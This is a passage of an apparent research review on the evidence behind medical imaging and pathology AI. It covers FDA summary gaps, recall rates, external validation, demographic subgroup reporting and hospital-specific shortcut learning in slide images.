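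The number of FUTURE-AI principles covered by each summary did not grow in the same way. Salih and colleagues estimated that the odds of covering at least three of the six changed by a ratio of 1.02 with each later year (95% confidence interval 0.88 to 1.19), where 1 means no change. The audit of 1,012 summaries found that devices from after the 2021 Good Machine Learning Practice principles had an average of 0.88 more characteristics reported, out of 17, than earlier devices.

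No published audit isolates the effect of the January 2025 draft guidance. Most cover only devices authorized in 2024 or earlier. Abulibdeh and colleagues covered nearly all of 2025 but gave no yearly figures. Salih and colleagues found that the share for fairness was highest in 2025, which is consistent with the draft having an effect. But the share for universality fell sharply after peaking at 45.5% in 2024, even though the draft also asks for tests at several sites.

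Timing is another reason for caution. According to Almarie and colleagues, the median 510(k) device in 2024 took 151 days from submission to clearance, and the median De Novo device took 372. A company that filed on January 7, 2025, the day FDA issued the draft, would typically have received 510(k) clearance in early June or a De Novo decision in January 2026. Many devices that FDA authorized in 2025 had therefore entered review before the draft existed, and their developers had designed the tests even earlier. The draft also does not ask for subgroup results in the public summary, so a company could follow it without changing what it publishes.

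A fair test would compare devices that companies submitted in the year before and the year after January 2025, with the same people coding both groups. It would also need to separate product types, since subgroup reporting would fall in a year with more scanners and fewer cancer detectors even if no company changed its reporting practices.

### What a silent summary can prove

When a summary contains no subgroup results, the company may never have calculated them, or it may have sent them to FDA and left them out of the public version. An audit cannot show which happened. Salih and colleagues write that missing evidence does not prove noncompliance. In the 2023 paper *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States*, FDA scientists acknowledged that the summaries may lack information that some readers need.

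There is reason to think that some of the missing results exist. The special controls require the labeling of radiology triage software to break down performance results, so FDA has very probably seen more than the one overall sensitivity that a triage product's summary may give. An audit of summaries would still count that product as reporting no breakdown. But the special controls do not cover every product on the list, and the unpublished results may be broken down only by lesion size or scanner type.

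Some devices did lack a clinical performance study. The 218 summaries in which manufacturers said so are much stronger evidence of this than the 180 that did not mention a study. But even an explicit statement can mislead, because a company may describe a test on stored images as bench testing and reserve "clinical" for studies that enroll patients.

Based on Windecker and colleagues' counts from the public summaries, FDA could have seen information on sex subgroups for anywhere from 16% to 76% of the 903 devices. The lower figure (145 devices) assumes that FDA saw this information only when the summary mentions it. The higher figure (685 devices) assumes that every company that did not deny having a clinical study sent it to FDA.

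To narrow the range, someone would have to compare the summaries with the confidential submissions. FDA holds both and can do this, but outside researchers cannot. Abulibdeh and colleagues told AuntMinnie that missing public evidence "is not proof the FDA is asleep". They consider it a separate problem that clinicians cannot read the agency's non-public information.

The audits provide strong evidence that people cannot use the public record to compare most products by site or subgroup, even if the underlying studies were excellent. A hospital choosing between two products that detect brain bleeds might find sensitivity in one summary, no clinical results in the other, and no breakdown by sex or scanner in either. It would need to ask both companies for the labeling and the full test results. Sebastián Cajas Ordóñez, a coauthor of the 1,357-device study, advises buyers to ask for the trial's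 registration number and main outcome, whether the test population resembles their own, and which patients the company excluded.

Public summaries also affect later products, because a manufacturer filing a 510(k) can usually see only the predicate's public summary. If that summary gives no results for patients over 80, the manufacturer has no published figure to match for that group, though FDA's reviewers could still ask for results in those patients.

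### What recalls add

A recall is the correction or removal of a device already on the market because of a fault, and it can be a software fix. If manufacturers had good evidence and just left it out of their summaries, devices with and without reported evidence should have similar recall rates. Two studies have compared these rates.

In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 devices with FDA's recall database in November 2024. They found 182 recall events affecting 60 devices (6.3%). They counted each pairing of a recall number and a device as an event, so a single fault could produce several. Of the 182 events, 109 involved diagnostic or measurement errors, and 79 occurred within a year of clearance.

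The team used the summaries to class each device as having no reported validation, a test on existing data or a prospective trial. After adjustment for company type, year of clearance and medical specialty, devices with no reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). If a device with reported validation had a 4% chance of a recall, a similar device without it would have about a 10% chance. The odds of a recall were 5.9 times as high for products from publicly traded companies as for others. Those companies may sell more units, which gives more chances for someone to notice a fault.

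The study did not adjust for whether the product included hardware, but Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) did in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, using the same 903 devices as Windecker and colleagues.

| Group of devices | Number | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical performance study reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| Company stated that it had done no study | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
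| No information on a study | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |
| Software only | 664 | 14 (2.1%) |
| Software combined with hardware | 239 | 29 (12.1%) |

The 180 devices whose summaries do not disclose whether a clinical study was done were recalled at about the same rate as devices with no study, and at nearly three times the rate of devices with one. This suggests that many of their manufacturers had no study to report, though 13 recalls are too few for a firm conclusion.

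Products with hardware had a recall rate almost six times that of software alone. A manufacturer can often get a new scanner with built-in AI cleared without a clinical study, and a scanner can break down in ways that software cannot. Recalls in the audit of 691 devices included a battery that ran low, a faulty locking mechanism that prevented scanning, and a scanner loud enough to risk hearing loss. Testing a model at more hospitals would not have revealed these faults, although software problems accounted for 85 of the 113 recalls.

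Ren and colleagues estimated hazard ratios, which compare how quickly recalls occur in two groups. The ratio was 4.45 for products with hardware and 1.39 for devices with no information on a clinical study. The second ratio had a 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) from 0.84 to 3.52, which includes 1, so the data are compatible with no difference. The team still lists missing clinical study information as a risk factor because it required only an 80% probability that the ratio was above 1.

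The true effect could be larger than 1.39. The researchers adjusted for problems that users and manufacturers reported after sale. If poor testing leads to such problems, and the problems lead to recalls, this adjustment removes part of the effect they wanted to measure. Their statistical method also shrinks weak estimates toward zero to avoid false positives among more than 30 factors.

Recalls are a poor measure of unequal performance because a company can recall a device only for a fault that someone has noticed. A radiologist who sees few Black patients may never notice that the software misses cancer more often in them. Among the 505 devices with a reported clinical study, companies recalled one of the 145 with information on sex subgroups and 12 of the 360 without it. If recalls were unrelated to this reporting, a difference at least this large in the same direction would occur by chance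 about 7% of the time.

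## What published radiology studies report

If a product's public summary gives no results by site or subgroup, a hospital can look for a published study. But much of the radiology literature describes research models that no company sells. A study of these models can show that a type of model tends to fail in a certain way, but not that a particular product does.

### How often researchers test at another hospital

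The best-known figure comes from *Design Characteristics of Studies Reporting the Performance of Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2019), in which Kim and colleagues examined 516 papers from January to mid-August 2018 on AI that makes diagnostic decisions from medical images. Only 31 (6%) tested the model on external data, and none of those 31 combined several institutions, prospective data collection and a representative group of patients.

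That figure may have been low even for its time. The 2022 review *Radiology artificial intelligence* covered 535 papers from 2015 to 2019, of which 169 (31%) included external validation. Sixty of the 169 used a public image collection. The other 109, a fifth of all the papers, tested models at another institution, and most of these were from 2018 and 2019. The review also covered models that outline organs or tumors, which Kim's team left out.

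Reviews published in 2026 put the share anywhere from 14% to 76%. In *Methodological quality of cardiac CT and MRI radiomics studies*, which covers models built on numerical measurements of an image's texture and shape, 21 of 154 studies had external validation. The count was 11 of 40 for difficult fractures in *Deep learning and hybrid architectures for atypical and complex bone fracture diagnosis*, and only one of the 40 tested its model prospectively. The share was 53% in *Artificial intelligence in spine care* and 69 of 91 in *Are AI Neuroimaging Models Ready for Clinical Use?*

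Much of this spread probably comes from differences in which papers reviewers included and what they counted as external. The neuroimaging reviewers recorded external validation in 69 studies but an external dataset in only 66, and the two counts cannot both be right under the usual definition.

Brain tumor studies can use the term "external validation" loosely. Of 213 studies in *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* (October 2026), 40 reported external validation, but most of those tested on another public benchmark. A typical team might train on the 2020 edition of BraTS, a collection of brain scans for an annual competition, and test on the 2021 edition. The later edition includes many of the same patients, so a team that does not remove the overlap is partly testing on its own training data. Tests on patients from several independent hospitals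 were rare.

### How far accuracy falls at a new site

*External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) compared internal and external results for 86 algorithms from 83 studies. Seventy (81%) did worse on external data. Performance, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by at least 0.05 for 42 algorithms and by at least 0.10 for 21 (24%). In the 2022 review of 535 papers, the same comparison was possible for 77 studies. Performance fell by 6% on average, with results ranging from a 4% improvement to a 44% loss. The usual loss is therefore modest, but a substantial minority of models lose a lot, and a hospital cannot tell in advance whether the model it is buying is one of them.

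These reviews mostly cover research models, and the true losses may be larger because teams tend to publish favorable results.

A much smaller, more recent review, *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues, 2025), found six studies from 2022 to mid-2025 that reported both internal and external results for diagnostic AI on CT or MRI scans. It reports a median fall in AUC of about 0.03 from internal to external testing, based on the four studies that gave an AUC for both.

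They also conclude that specificity falls most, by up to 24 percentage points. That number comes from one study of neck fractures, in which specificity dropped from 94% to 70% in older trauma patients. In the other three studies that reported specificity for both tests, it rose twice and fell by one point once. The fracture study used 50 patients with fractures and 50 without, so the 95% confidence interval for the 70% is about 56% to 81%. The drop is probably real, but it is weak evidence about radiology AI in general.

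One of the six studies tested a marketed product, a CE-marked program that detects prostate cancer on MRI. Its AUC fell from 0.95 internally to 0.91 externally, and its sensitivity and specificity each fell by one point.

### The evidence behind products on sale in Europe

Three surveys by overlapping teams in the Netherlands cover the published evidence for CE-marked radiology software. Van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, found no peer-reviewed paper on effectiveness for 64 of 100 products. Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025) repeated the survey, under the same main title, for products on sale in March 2023. *Commercial AI for CT lung cancer screening* (Antonissen, Schalekamp and colleagues, 2026) covers only products that find and measure lung nodules.

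| | Market in 2020 | Market in 2023 | Lung nodule products in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 100 | 173 | 16 |
| With at least one peer-reviewed paper | 36% | 66% | 62.5% |
| Papers examined | 237 | 421 added since the first survey | 60 |
| Data from several centers | 30.0% | 40.9% | 40.0% |
| Data from several countries | 14.8% | 10.5% | 6.7% |
| Scanners from several manufacturers | 24.9% | 33.7% | 25.0% |
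| Prospective design | 19.0% | 15.7% | 6.7% |
| Independent of the vendor | 48.9% | 44.7% | 45.0% |

The evidence has grown substantially, partly because more existing products now have papers. Among the 85 products in both of the first two surveys, the share with a paper rose from 39% to 81%. Some of that rise reflects survival, since the comparison excludes products that companies withdrew between the surveys. The rise in multicenter data is unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.01), but the falls in multinational, prospective and independent studies could be.

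In these surveys, a product counts as having evidence if it has even one qualifying paper. In the first survey, a paper qualified if the test data were separate from the training data, so a test on held-out patients from the development hospital could count. All three teams recorded the number of centers, countries and scanner manufacturers, but not whether a paper reported results by sex, age or race.

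In the lung survey, none of the 16 products was certified to detect nodules inside the airways or cancers that appear as cysts, although two of the four main sets of screening recommendations cover them. A product can therefore report good sensitivity for "nodules" while its test set leaves out the disease subgroups it cannot find. Six of the 16 had no published evidence, and two still had the self-certified class I status that the older European rules allowed.

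### Subgroup results for marketed products

The largest count of subgroup reporting is *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (Walston, Takita and colleagues, 2026). It covers 545 external tests, published from 2010 to November 2024, of 252 radiology products on sale in the United States or Europe. Of these tests, 392 split their patients by sex, age or race and ethnicity, but only 77 (14% of the 545) gave both the number of patients in each group and the product's performance in each group.

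Of the 453 studies where a comparison by sex made sense, 366 gave the numbers of men and women, and 59 of those also gave results for each. Sixty-seven studies reported performance by age band, but 27 of them did not say how many patients were in each band, so readers cannot judge those figures. Forty-five studies reported race or ethnicity, and eight of those gave both patient numbers and results by group. In 12 of the 45, nearly all the patients belonged to one group.

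Subgroup reporting varied by type of image. About 30% of chest X-ray and bone X-ray studies gave results for at least one subgroup, compared with 16% for mammography, 10% for CT and 8% for MRI. The studies were also concentrated on a few products. More than half of the products had a single study, while Lunit INSIGHT CXR, a chest X-ray program, had 34, of which 16 gave performance for at least one subgroup.

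Walston and colleagues found no evidence that newer studies report subgroup results more often. The odds ratio per publication year was 1.039 (95% confidence interval 0.959 to 1.127). They conclude that reporting has not become more common, but the interval is too wide to support that. Over ten years, its upper end would mean that the odds more than tripled, and its lower end that they fell by a third. Company sponsorship made no detectable difference either, though that interval was also wide. One researcher searched for and selected the studies, so the exact counts could change if someone else repeated the work.

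To show what an overall figure can hide, the team calculated the worst sensitivity that a subgroup could have:

lowest possible subgroup sensitivity = 1 − (1 − overall sensitivity) / subgroup's share of patients

Lunit's program averaged 84% sensitivity across the studies, in which women made up 47% of patients. With that average, its sensitivity in women could be as low as 66%, but only if it found every case in men. Asian patients typically made up 14% of the datasets that recorded race. For a group of that size, sensitivity could be zero whenever overall sensitivity is 86% or less. These are mathematical limits, and nothing in the data suggests that the program performs so badly in either group.

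The team also checked whether existing studies could fill the gap if their authors released the missing results. Of 21 datasets from tests of tuberculosis products, 14 probably lacked the 139 infected patients of each sex needed to estimate a sensitivity of 90% with a margin of error of 5 percentage points. Even with 139 per sex, sensitivity would have to differ between the sexes by about 12 points for a study to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

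### What public image collections record

Many researchers test on public collections, so they can study only the subgroups that those files identify. The three most widely used collections consist of American chest X-rays. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) lists what each contained when the study used it.

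| Collection | Source | Images | Patients | Sex and age | Race or ethnicity | Insurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, Boston | 371,858 | 65,079 | Yes | For most images | For most images |
| CheXpert | Stanford | 223,648 | 64,740 | Yes | No | No |
| ChestX-ray14 | NIH Clinical Center | 112,120 | 30,805 | Yes | No | No |

A team that trains a model on CheXpert and tests it on the NIH images has an external test but cannot break down the results by race. MIMIC-CXR allows results by race, but all of its patients attended one Boston hospital. Stanford later released race data for CheXpert, which partly solved the problem.

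Native American patients account for only 0.29% of the MIMIC-CXR images, or at most about 1,080 images before the split into training and test sets. Insurance type is a rough proxy for income. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues excluded Medicare patients because Medicare mainly covers people over 65, so any difference in that group could reflect age rather than income.

The NIH hospital admits only patients whose illness its researchers are studying, so the patients in its collection may not resemble patients elsewhere. In all three collections, software extracted the diagnoses from radiologists' written reports, and nobody had checked whether the software made more mistakes for some patient groups than for others.

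*Performance of an Artificial Intelligence Support System on Screening Mammography Cases* (2025) cites a review that found few public mammography collections with race and ethnicity data.

Walston and colleagues suggest that a hospital whose records lack race could test the product on a benchmark collection that includes it, as well as on its own data, and publish both results. This would work only if the manufacturer had not trained the product on that collection. Developers have used the large chest X-ray collections so widely that a hospital would have to ask the manufacturer whether it had.

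### Chest X-ray models and missed disease

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues trained research models on each of the three collections, and on all three combined, to recognize a range of findings. One label, "no finding", meant that the X-ray showed no disease. They defined underdiagnosis as the share of sick patients the model gave that label, since a triage system would put those patients last. They trained each model five times with different random starting points and averaged the results.

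In MIMIC-CXR, underdiagnosis was more common in women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes. It was often more common still in patients who belonged to more than one of these groups. For example, the model missed disease in Hispanic women more often than in White women. The pattern by sex and age was similar in CheXpert and the combined data.

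In the NIH collection the pattern reversed, and men and patients over 80 had the highest rates. The researchers suggest this may be partly because the test set had only 37 "no finding" images from patients over 80. NIH's selective admissions and different labeling method could also matter. Whatever the cause, a developer cannot assume that the group at risk in one hospital's data will be the group at risk in another's.

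Groups with more missed disease also had fewer false alarms. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues take this as a sign that the models selectively underdiagnose these groups, because a model that was less accurate for them would make more errors of both kinds. But using one threshold for every group can produce the same pattern, and *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) attributes the differences to it. For example, few patients under 20 are sick, so a well-calibrated model gives them low risk estimates and misses a larger share of those who are. The model's "healthy" classifications were correct more often for young patients than for older ones.

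If the threshold is the cause, a separate threshold for each group could help. However, Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues object that the number of thresholds multiplies with each added characteristic and that small groups have too few patients to set one accurately. Separate thresholds would not correct the labels either, which may repeat doctors' underdiagnosis of some of these groups.

Other studies also often find the largest gaps between age groups. *Evaluating the Impact of Medical Image Reconstruction on Downstream AI Fairness* (2026) reports an average equalized odds difference for research classifiers of 0.05 by sex, 0.07 by race and 0.17 by age, so reporting only sex and race would have missed the largest gap.

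### Race in the image, and corrections that fail elsewhere

A model can treat racial groups differently only if something in its input differs between them. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) reports that research models could be trained to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images. On external data, the AUC was 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT and 0.81 for mammograms. Radiologists had generally assumed that X-rays did not reveal a patient's race.

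The team then looked for an obvious explanation and found none. Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and diagnoses reached at most 0.61. A model that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached about 0.65. For most parts of the chest X-ray, a ninth of the image worked almost as well as the whole. The models kept working even after the researchers filtered out so much detail that a person could no longer recognize the anatomy.

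The result may not apply to every kind of image. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022), researchers could predict age and sex from heart ultrasound videos at more than one institution, but their race predictions were weaker and did not generalize well across institutions. They concluded that the model was inferring race from related characteristics. Gichoya and colleagues showed that images contain information about race that a model trained to detect disease could use, but not that such a model does use it.

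Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained 3,456 research models on MIMIC-CXR, a collection of chest X-rays from a Boston hospital, varying the disease, the demographic characteristic, the settings and the training method. They then tested the models on five other chest X-ray collections from around the world. Some training methods gave more weight to groups with worse results, and others tried to remove demographic information from the model's internal representation of the image. The models used demographic shortcuts to predict disease. Several methods narrowed the gaps between groups on new patients from the Boston hospital while keeping accuracy high.

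The models that best balanced accuracy and fairness in Boston often did not do so at the other hospitals. A correction for bias fits the mix of patients, diseases and imaging habits in the developer's data, and that mix differs between hospitals. Models whose internal representations carried the least demographic information tended to have smaller fairness gaps at other hospitals, so developers who cannot test elsewhere would do better to choose a model on that basis than by the smallest gap in their own data. For buyers, this means a company's evidence of reduced bias needs the same external testing as its evidence of accuracy.

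### Foundation models

Many newer systems start from a foundation model, which developers train on a very large collection of images and then adapt to particular tasks. Studies so far, all on research models, have not shown that this more varied training shrinks the performance gaps between groups.

RSNA (2023), the radiology society that publishes *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence*, announced a study in which Ben Glocker's team at Imperial College London compared a chest X-ray foundation model with a conventional one on 127,118 images. The foundation model's internal features differed significantly between men and women and between Asian and Black patients. Its performance was below its average across all groups by about 7% for women on "no finding" and by about 11% for Black patients in detecting fluid around the lungs. The team warned that such a model may be unsafe for clinical use.

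*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) evaluates a model that learns from X-rays paired with their written reports, so nobody has to label the images by hand. On MIMIC-CXR, the underdiagnosis rate differed by about 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40. Both groups had more than 25,000 images, so a small sample does not explain the gap. The model also underdiagnosed marginalized groups more than board-certified radiologists did.

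### Mammography

The evidence on AI is strongest for breast screening, partly because screening programs record who took part and which women later developed cancer. Subgroup results for breast screening have also come from ordinary screening populations more often than those for other radiology tasks.

*Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography* (2025), a Swedish study, tested three AI systems. It identifies them only as AI-1, AI-2 and AI-3, so a hospital cannot match the results to a product. All three performed significantly better in women over 70 than in women aged 40 to 49. Setting each threshold using only the younger women, then applying it to a population with the correct mix of ages, raised cancer detection by 19% to 36% but raised false positives by 130% to 232%, because a threshold low enough for women in their forties is too low for other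 ages. With a threshold set on women aged 70 to 74, cancer detection and false positives both fell. A developer's choice of test population can therefore change a product's behavior in every subgroup, even if the model stays the same.

Three British studies give results by ethnicity. The largest, *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results* (2025), used 306,839 screening cases from three regions to simulate a commercial system as the second of two readers. Cancer detection and the share of recalled women who had cancer were at least as good as with two human readers in every group by age, breast density and ethnicity. On its own, the AI flagged 41.2% of interval cancers (those diagnosed between screening rounds). The figure ranged from 33.3% to 46.8% across subgroups and was highest in dense breasts. The study was retrospective, so it could not show whether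 radiologists would have acted on those flags.

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (March 2026) compared a system still in feasibility testing with the first human reader. To pass a limit set in advance, the AI needed a confidence interval in each subgroup that ruled out its being more than 5 points worse than the reader. The AI missed this limit for sensitivity in two subgroups. Among women from the most deprived tenth of neighborhoods, its sensitivity was 7 points higher than the reader's, but the interval ran from 10 points lower to 24 points higher. Among women of mixed ethnicity, its sensitivity was about 5 points lower, with an interval from 16 points lower to no difference.

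The researchers describe the analysis as exploratory and report no concerning disparities. That conclusion is reasonable for the first group, since the 2,192 women would include only about 22 cancers if one woman in a hundred had the disease. The result for women of mixed ethnicity is harder to dismiss because the whole interval indicates worse performance, and it needs a larger study.

*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (March 2026) followed the process further, to the step where another reader settles disagreements, in 45,602 women. It also found no notable differences between subgroups, but 25 of its 29 subgroups had fewer than 300 cancers. With 300 cancers and a sensitivity of 70%, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points. On images from Siemens machines, sensitivity was 5.7 points lower with AI than without, based on 35 cancers.

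All three studies compare AI with human readers within each subgroup. That comparison suits a screening program deciding whether to replace a reader, but it does not show that the AI works equally well for everyone. If radiologists and the software both miss more cancers in dense breasts, the software can match the radiologists in every density group even though women with dense breasts get worse results.

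American evidence on performance by race is more limited. A 2025 study of an AI support system for three-dimensional mammograms found no significant difference in sensitivity or specificity by age, race and ethnicity, or breast density, but it included only 202 patients, all from one institution and all referred for biopsy.

Antonissen and colleagues cite two large studies of marketed products, published after their 2023 survey closed, as a sign that evidence in breast screening is maturing. In Germany, the PRAIM study followed 463,094 women aged 50 to 69 at 12 screening sites, where radiologists chose whether to use the program Vara. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with it and 5.7 without. The study did not include women in their forties, for whom the Swedish researchers found the weakest performance. Sweden's MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard reading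 by two radiologists or to reading supported by the program Transpara. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. The trial ran at a single center with one type of mammography machine, and the researchers did not collect race or ethnicity.

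## What published pathology studies report

Before a computer can analyze a biopsy, technicians fix the tissue in formalin or freeze it, slice it thinly, and usually stain the slices with hematoxylin and eosin, which turn cell nuclei purple and most other tissue pink. A scanner then converts the glass slide into a whole-slide image. Each step can vary between hospitals, which differ in their dye recipes, staining times, scanner settings and file compression. The image is too large for most neural networks to process at once, so programs usually cut it into small square tiles, score the tiles and combine the scores.

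The FDA has authorized only a handful of programs that interpret tissue slides, compared with more than a thousand AI-enabled radiology devices, so most published pathology studies describe research models. Many of these models were trained on one public archive, The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), which holds more than 20,000 digital slides of 24 tumor types, linked to clinical and genetic records. Hundreds of sites contributed tissue. Splitting these slides at random into training and test sets is internal validation, even though it can look like a multi-site test, because the same hospitals supply both sets.

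### How a slide reveals its hospital

Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021) trained a network to identify the hospital that had supplied each slide, using slides from more than 3,000 TCGA patients with six types of cancer (*The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*). The network's average AUC for telling one hospital from the rest ranged from 0.964 for squamous lung cancer to 0.998 for kidney cancer. A model that used the patients' clinical characteristics instead of their slides averaged 0.623, so differences in the recorded characteristics explain little of the network's success.

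Developers often try to remove differences between hospitals' images with stain normalization, which adjusts every image to a common color standard. After each type of normalization the team tried, the network could still identify which hospital an image came from, with an average AUC above 0.85 for every cancer type. Measures of image texture varied more between hospitals than color did, and normalization barely changed them.

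The team also ran a simulation to compare the effects of staining and real differences between patients. They trained models on breast cancer slides from a single hospital to pick out 23 target slides from a group of 69. The targets were easier to find when more of the tumors in them were estrogen receptor-negative, a real biological difference, but an artificial stain had a much stronger effect. When all 23 targets had the stain, the AUC was 1.00, and the best normalization method reduced it only to 0.934.

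These hospital signatures inflate measured accuracy in the following way:

1. Hospitals contribute different patients. In the breast cancer collection, for example, the disease progressed within three years in most patients at only two sites.
2. The developer splits the slides at random, so each hospital has slides in both the training and test sets.
3. During training, the model learns that slides with a certain color and texture usually come from patients whose disease progressed.
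4. Test slides from the same hospital have the same color and texture, so the model's guesses are often right.
5. At a new hospital, the color and texture no longer predict progression, and the advantage disappears.

Suppose two hospitals each contribute 100 patients, and the disease progresses in 80 patients at hospital A and 20 at hospital B. A model that only recognizes the hospital, and ranks every hospital A patient above every hospital B patient, has an AUC of 0.80. At a third hospital its AUC would be about 0.50, because it has learned nothing about tumors.

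### Keeping hospitals apart

To prevent this, Howard and colleagues put all of a hospital's slides on the same side of the split. Their method, preserved-site cross-validation, divides the hospitals into three groups (folds), trains on two and tests on the third, then repeats until each fold has been the test set once. Each fold contains several hospitals, unlike in leave-one-site-out testing, so the method suits an archive where many sites supplied few slides.

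Assigning hospitals at random could put most of the patients with a rare mutation into one fold. The team therefore used an optimization program to balance the folds. If n(s,c) is the number of patients at hospital s with outcome c, and N(c) is the total with that outcome, one way to write the goal is to choose the assignment that minimizes

Σ over folds f and outcomes c of [Σ over hospitals s in f of n(s,c) − N(c)/3]²

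The sum is zero when every fold has exactly a third of the patients with each outcome. The method matched the balance of an ordinary split for 32 of the 58 features studied. It left a substantial imbalance for seven, all in colorectal cancer, where fewer sites had contributed.

The researchers then trained models to predict all 58 features with both kinds of split. Keeping hospitals apart lowered the AUC by 0.069 on average. Of the 56 features that models could predict with an ordinary split, 51 had a lower AUC and 20 were no longer predictable. The table shows some of the larger changes.

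| What the model predicted | AUC, ordinary split | AUC, hospitals kept apart |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic ancestry, breast cancer | 0.798 | 0.507 |
| Genetic ancestry, colorectal cancer | 0.883 | 0.795 |
| RHOA mutation, head and neck cancer | 0.733 | 0.470 |
| ALK gene fusion, lung adenocarcinoma | 0.637 | 0.417 |
| Progression within three years, squamous lung cancer | 0.589 | 0.485 |
| Mucinous type, colorectal cancer | 0.788 | 0.712 |

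Models mostly kept their accuracy when predicting features that clearly affect the tissue's appearance. They graded head and neck tumors equally well with either split, and could still detect BRAF mutations in colorectal cancer. Results are therefore most at risk of being inflated in the studies that attract the most interest, where a model predicts survival or a mutation that pathologists cannot see on an ordinary slide.

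Staining explains only part of the fall in AUC. Some mutations were rare, so chance could have moved their AUC considerably in either direction. Keeping hospitals separate in the data split can also hide a real biological link if it occurs only in one hospital's patients. The method still tests a model within a single archive. Howard and colleagues regard external validation as the gold standard and suggest using their split, which takes fewer resources, to identify models that are unlikely to pass it.

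One study still recommends stain normalization, even though it cannot hide which hospital a slide came from. With the best-performing normalization method, 17.5% of predictable features could no longer be detected when the training and test slides came from different hospitals, compared with 35.7% without normalization.

Hospital signatures can also cause errors for particular groups of patients. The University of Chicago was the only breast cancer site where most patients had African ancestry. Models trained on some of its slides were more likely than models trained without them to label tiles from its patients of European ancestry as coming from patients of African ancestry. The models apparently associated the hospital's staining with ancestry. The comparison included only three patients of European ancestry, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

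### How often studies test at other sites

McGenity, Clarke and colleagues (2024) published the broadest review of accuracy, *Artificial intelligence in digital pathology*. They searched three databases in June 2022 and found 100 studies of AI that diagnosed disease from whole-slide images, covering more than 152,000 slides. Pooling the 48 studies with usable data gave an average sensitivity of 96.3% (95% confidence interval 94.1% to 97.7%) and specificity of 93.3% (90.5% to 95.4%).

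These averages probably overstate how well the models would work in a new laboratory. The reviewers rated each study with QUADAS-2, a standard tool for judging studies of diagnostic accuracy. In 99% of the studies, at least one area had a high or unclear risk of bias or raised concerns about whether the results applied to the review's question. Many papers did not clearly explain how the researchers selected cases or separated development data from test data.

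Of the 67 studies on breast, chest, skin, digestive tract, and liver and pancreatic disease in the review's tables, 30 had external validation, 32 did not, and five were unclear. The share with external validation ranged from eight of 11 chest studies to one of eight skin studies. Eight of the 11 chest studies used TCGA slides. One of these trained on 1,481 slides and tested on 323, all from TCGA, with no external data. Its accuracy could therefore partly reflect the hospital effect, unless the team kept slides from the same hospital out of both the training and test sets at once.

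Studies also measure accuracy in different units. Half of the 16 breast studies measured it per tile, but a pathologist needs a result for the slide or the patient. Suppose a model correctly clears 99.9% of healthy tiles, a healthy slide has 1,000 tiles, and errors are independent. If one flagged tile is enough to flag the slide, the model will clear only 37% of healthy slides. Real programs combine tile scores more carefully than this, but accuracy per tile is still a poor guide to how many patients would get a false alarm.

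Newer reviews do not provide a clear update. *Deployment of Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Oral Pathology* (2026) covers studies from January 2020 to May 2025 and includes only those with external or multicenter validation, so it cannot show how common such validation is. It reports sensitivity above 96% and specificity above 93% from large meta-analyses and externally validated studies. These figures match the averages in McGenity's review, so they may largely come from the same evidence and should not count as independent confirmation.

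### Evidence on commercial products

AI pathology products on sale in Europe have had little independent review. *Public evidence on AI products for digital pathology* (Matthews, McGenity and colleagues, 2024) identified 26 products on the market in the European Economic Area or Great Britain. Manufacturers had self-certified 24 of them, so no independent body had to review their evidence before sale. Only 11 products (42%) had a peer-reviewed external validation study, and 10 (38%) had a peer-reviewed internal one.

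Some older products can stay on the EU market until the end of 2028, so a laboratory may be choosing between a product whose evidence a notified body has assessed and one whose evidence only the manufacturer has seen.

A January 2026 review, *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes*, also concludes that relatively few commercial pathology products have peer-reviewed external validation. It recommends that every laboratory verify a product locally before using it, and that developers state how far their evidence has progressed, from retrospective internal tests to studies in routine care. This would help buyers because two products can both have a sensitivity of 95% even if one was tested on its developer's own slides and the other at ten unfamiliar hospitals.

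### Accuracy by race

The best-known study of racial gaps in pathology models is *Demographic bias in misdiagnosis by computational pathology models* (2024), by Vaidya and colleagues. They trained research models on public collections, including TCGA, and compared results for White and Black patients. With common modeling methods, the AUC was higher for White patients by 3.0 percentage points for breast cancer subtyping, 10.9 points for lung cancer subtyping, and 16.0 points for predicting IDH1 mutations in gliomas, a type of brain tumor.

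Vaidya and colleagues then tried larger foundation models pretrained on slides. These narrowed the gaps more than adding bias-correction methods to weaker models did, but did not eliminate them. This is more encouraging than the results of chest X-ray studies of foundation models, which have not shown that broader pretraining shrinks racial gaps. The team also found gaps for other demographic characteristics and urged regulators to require results by demographic group.

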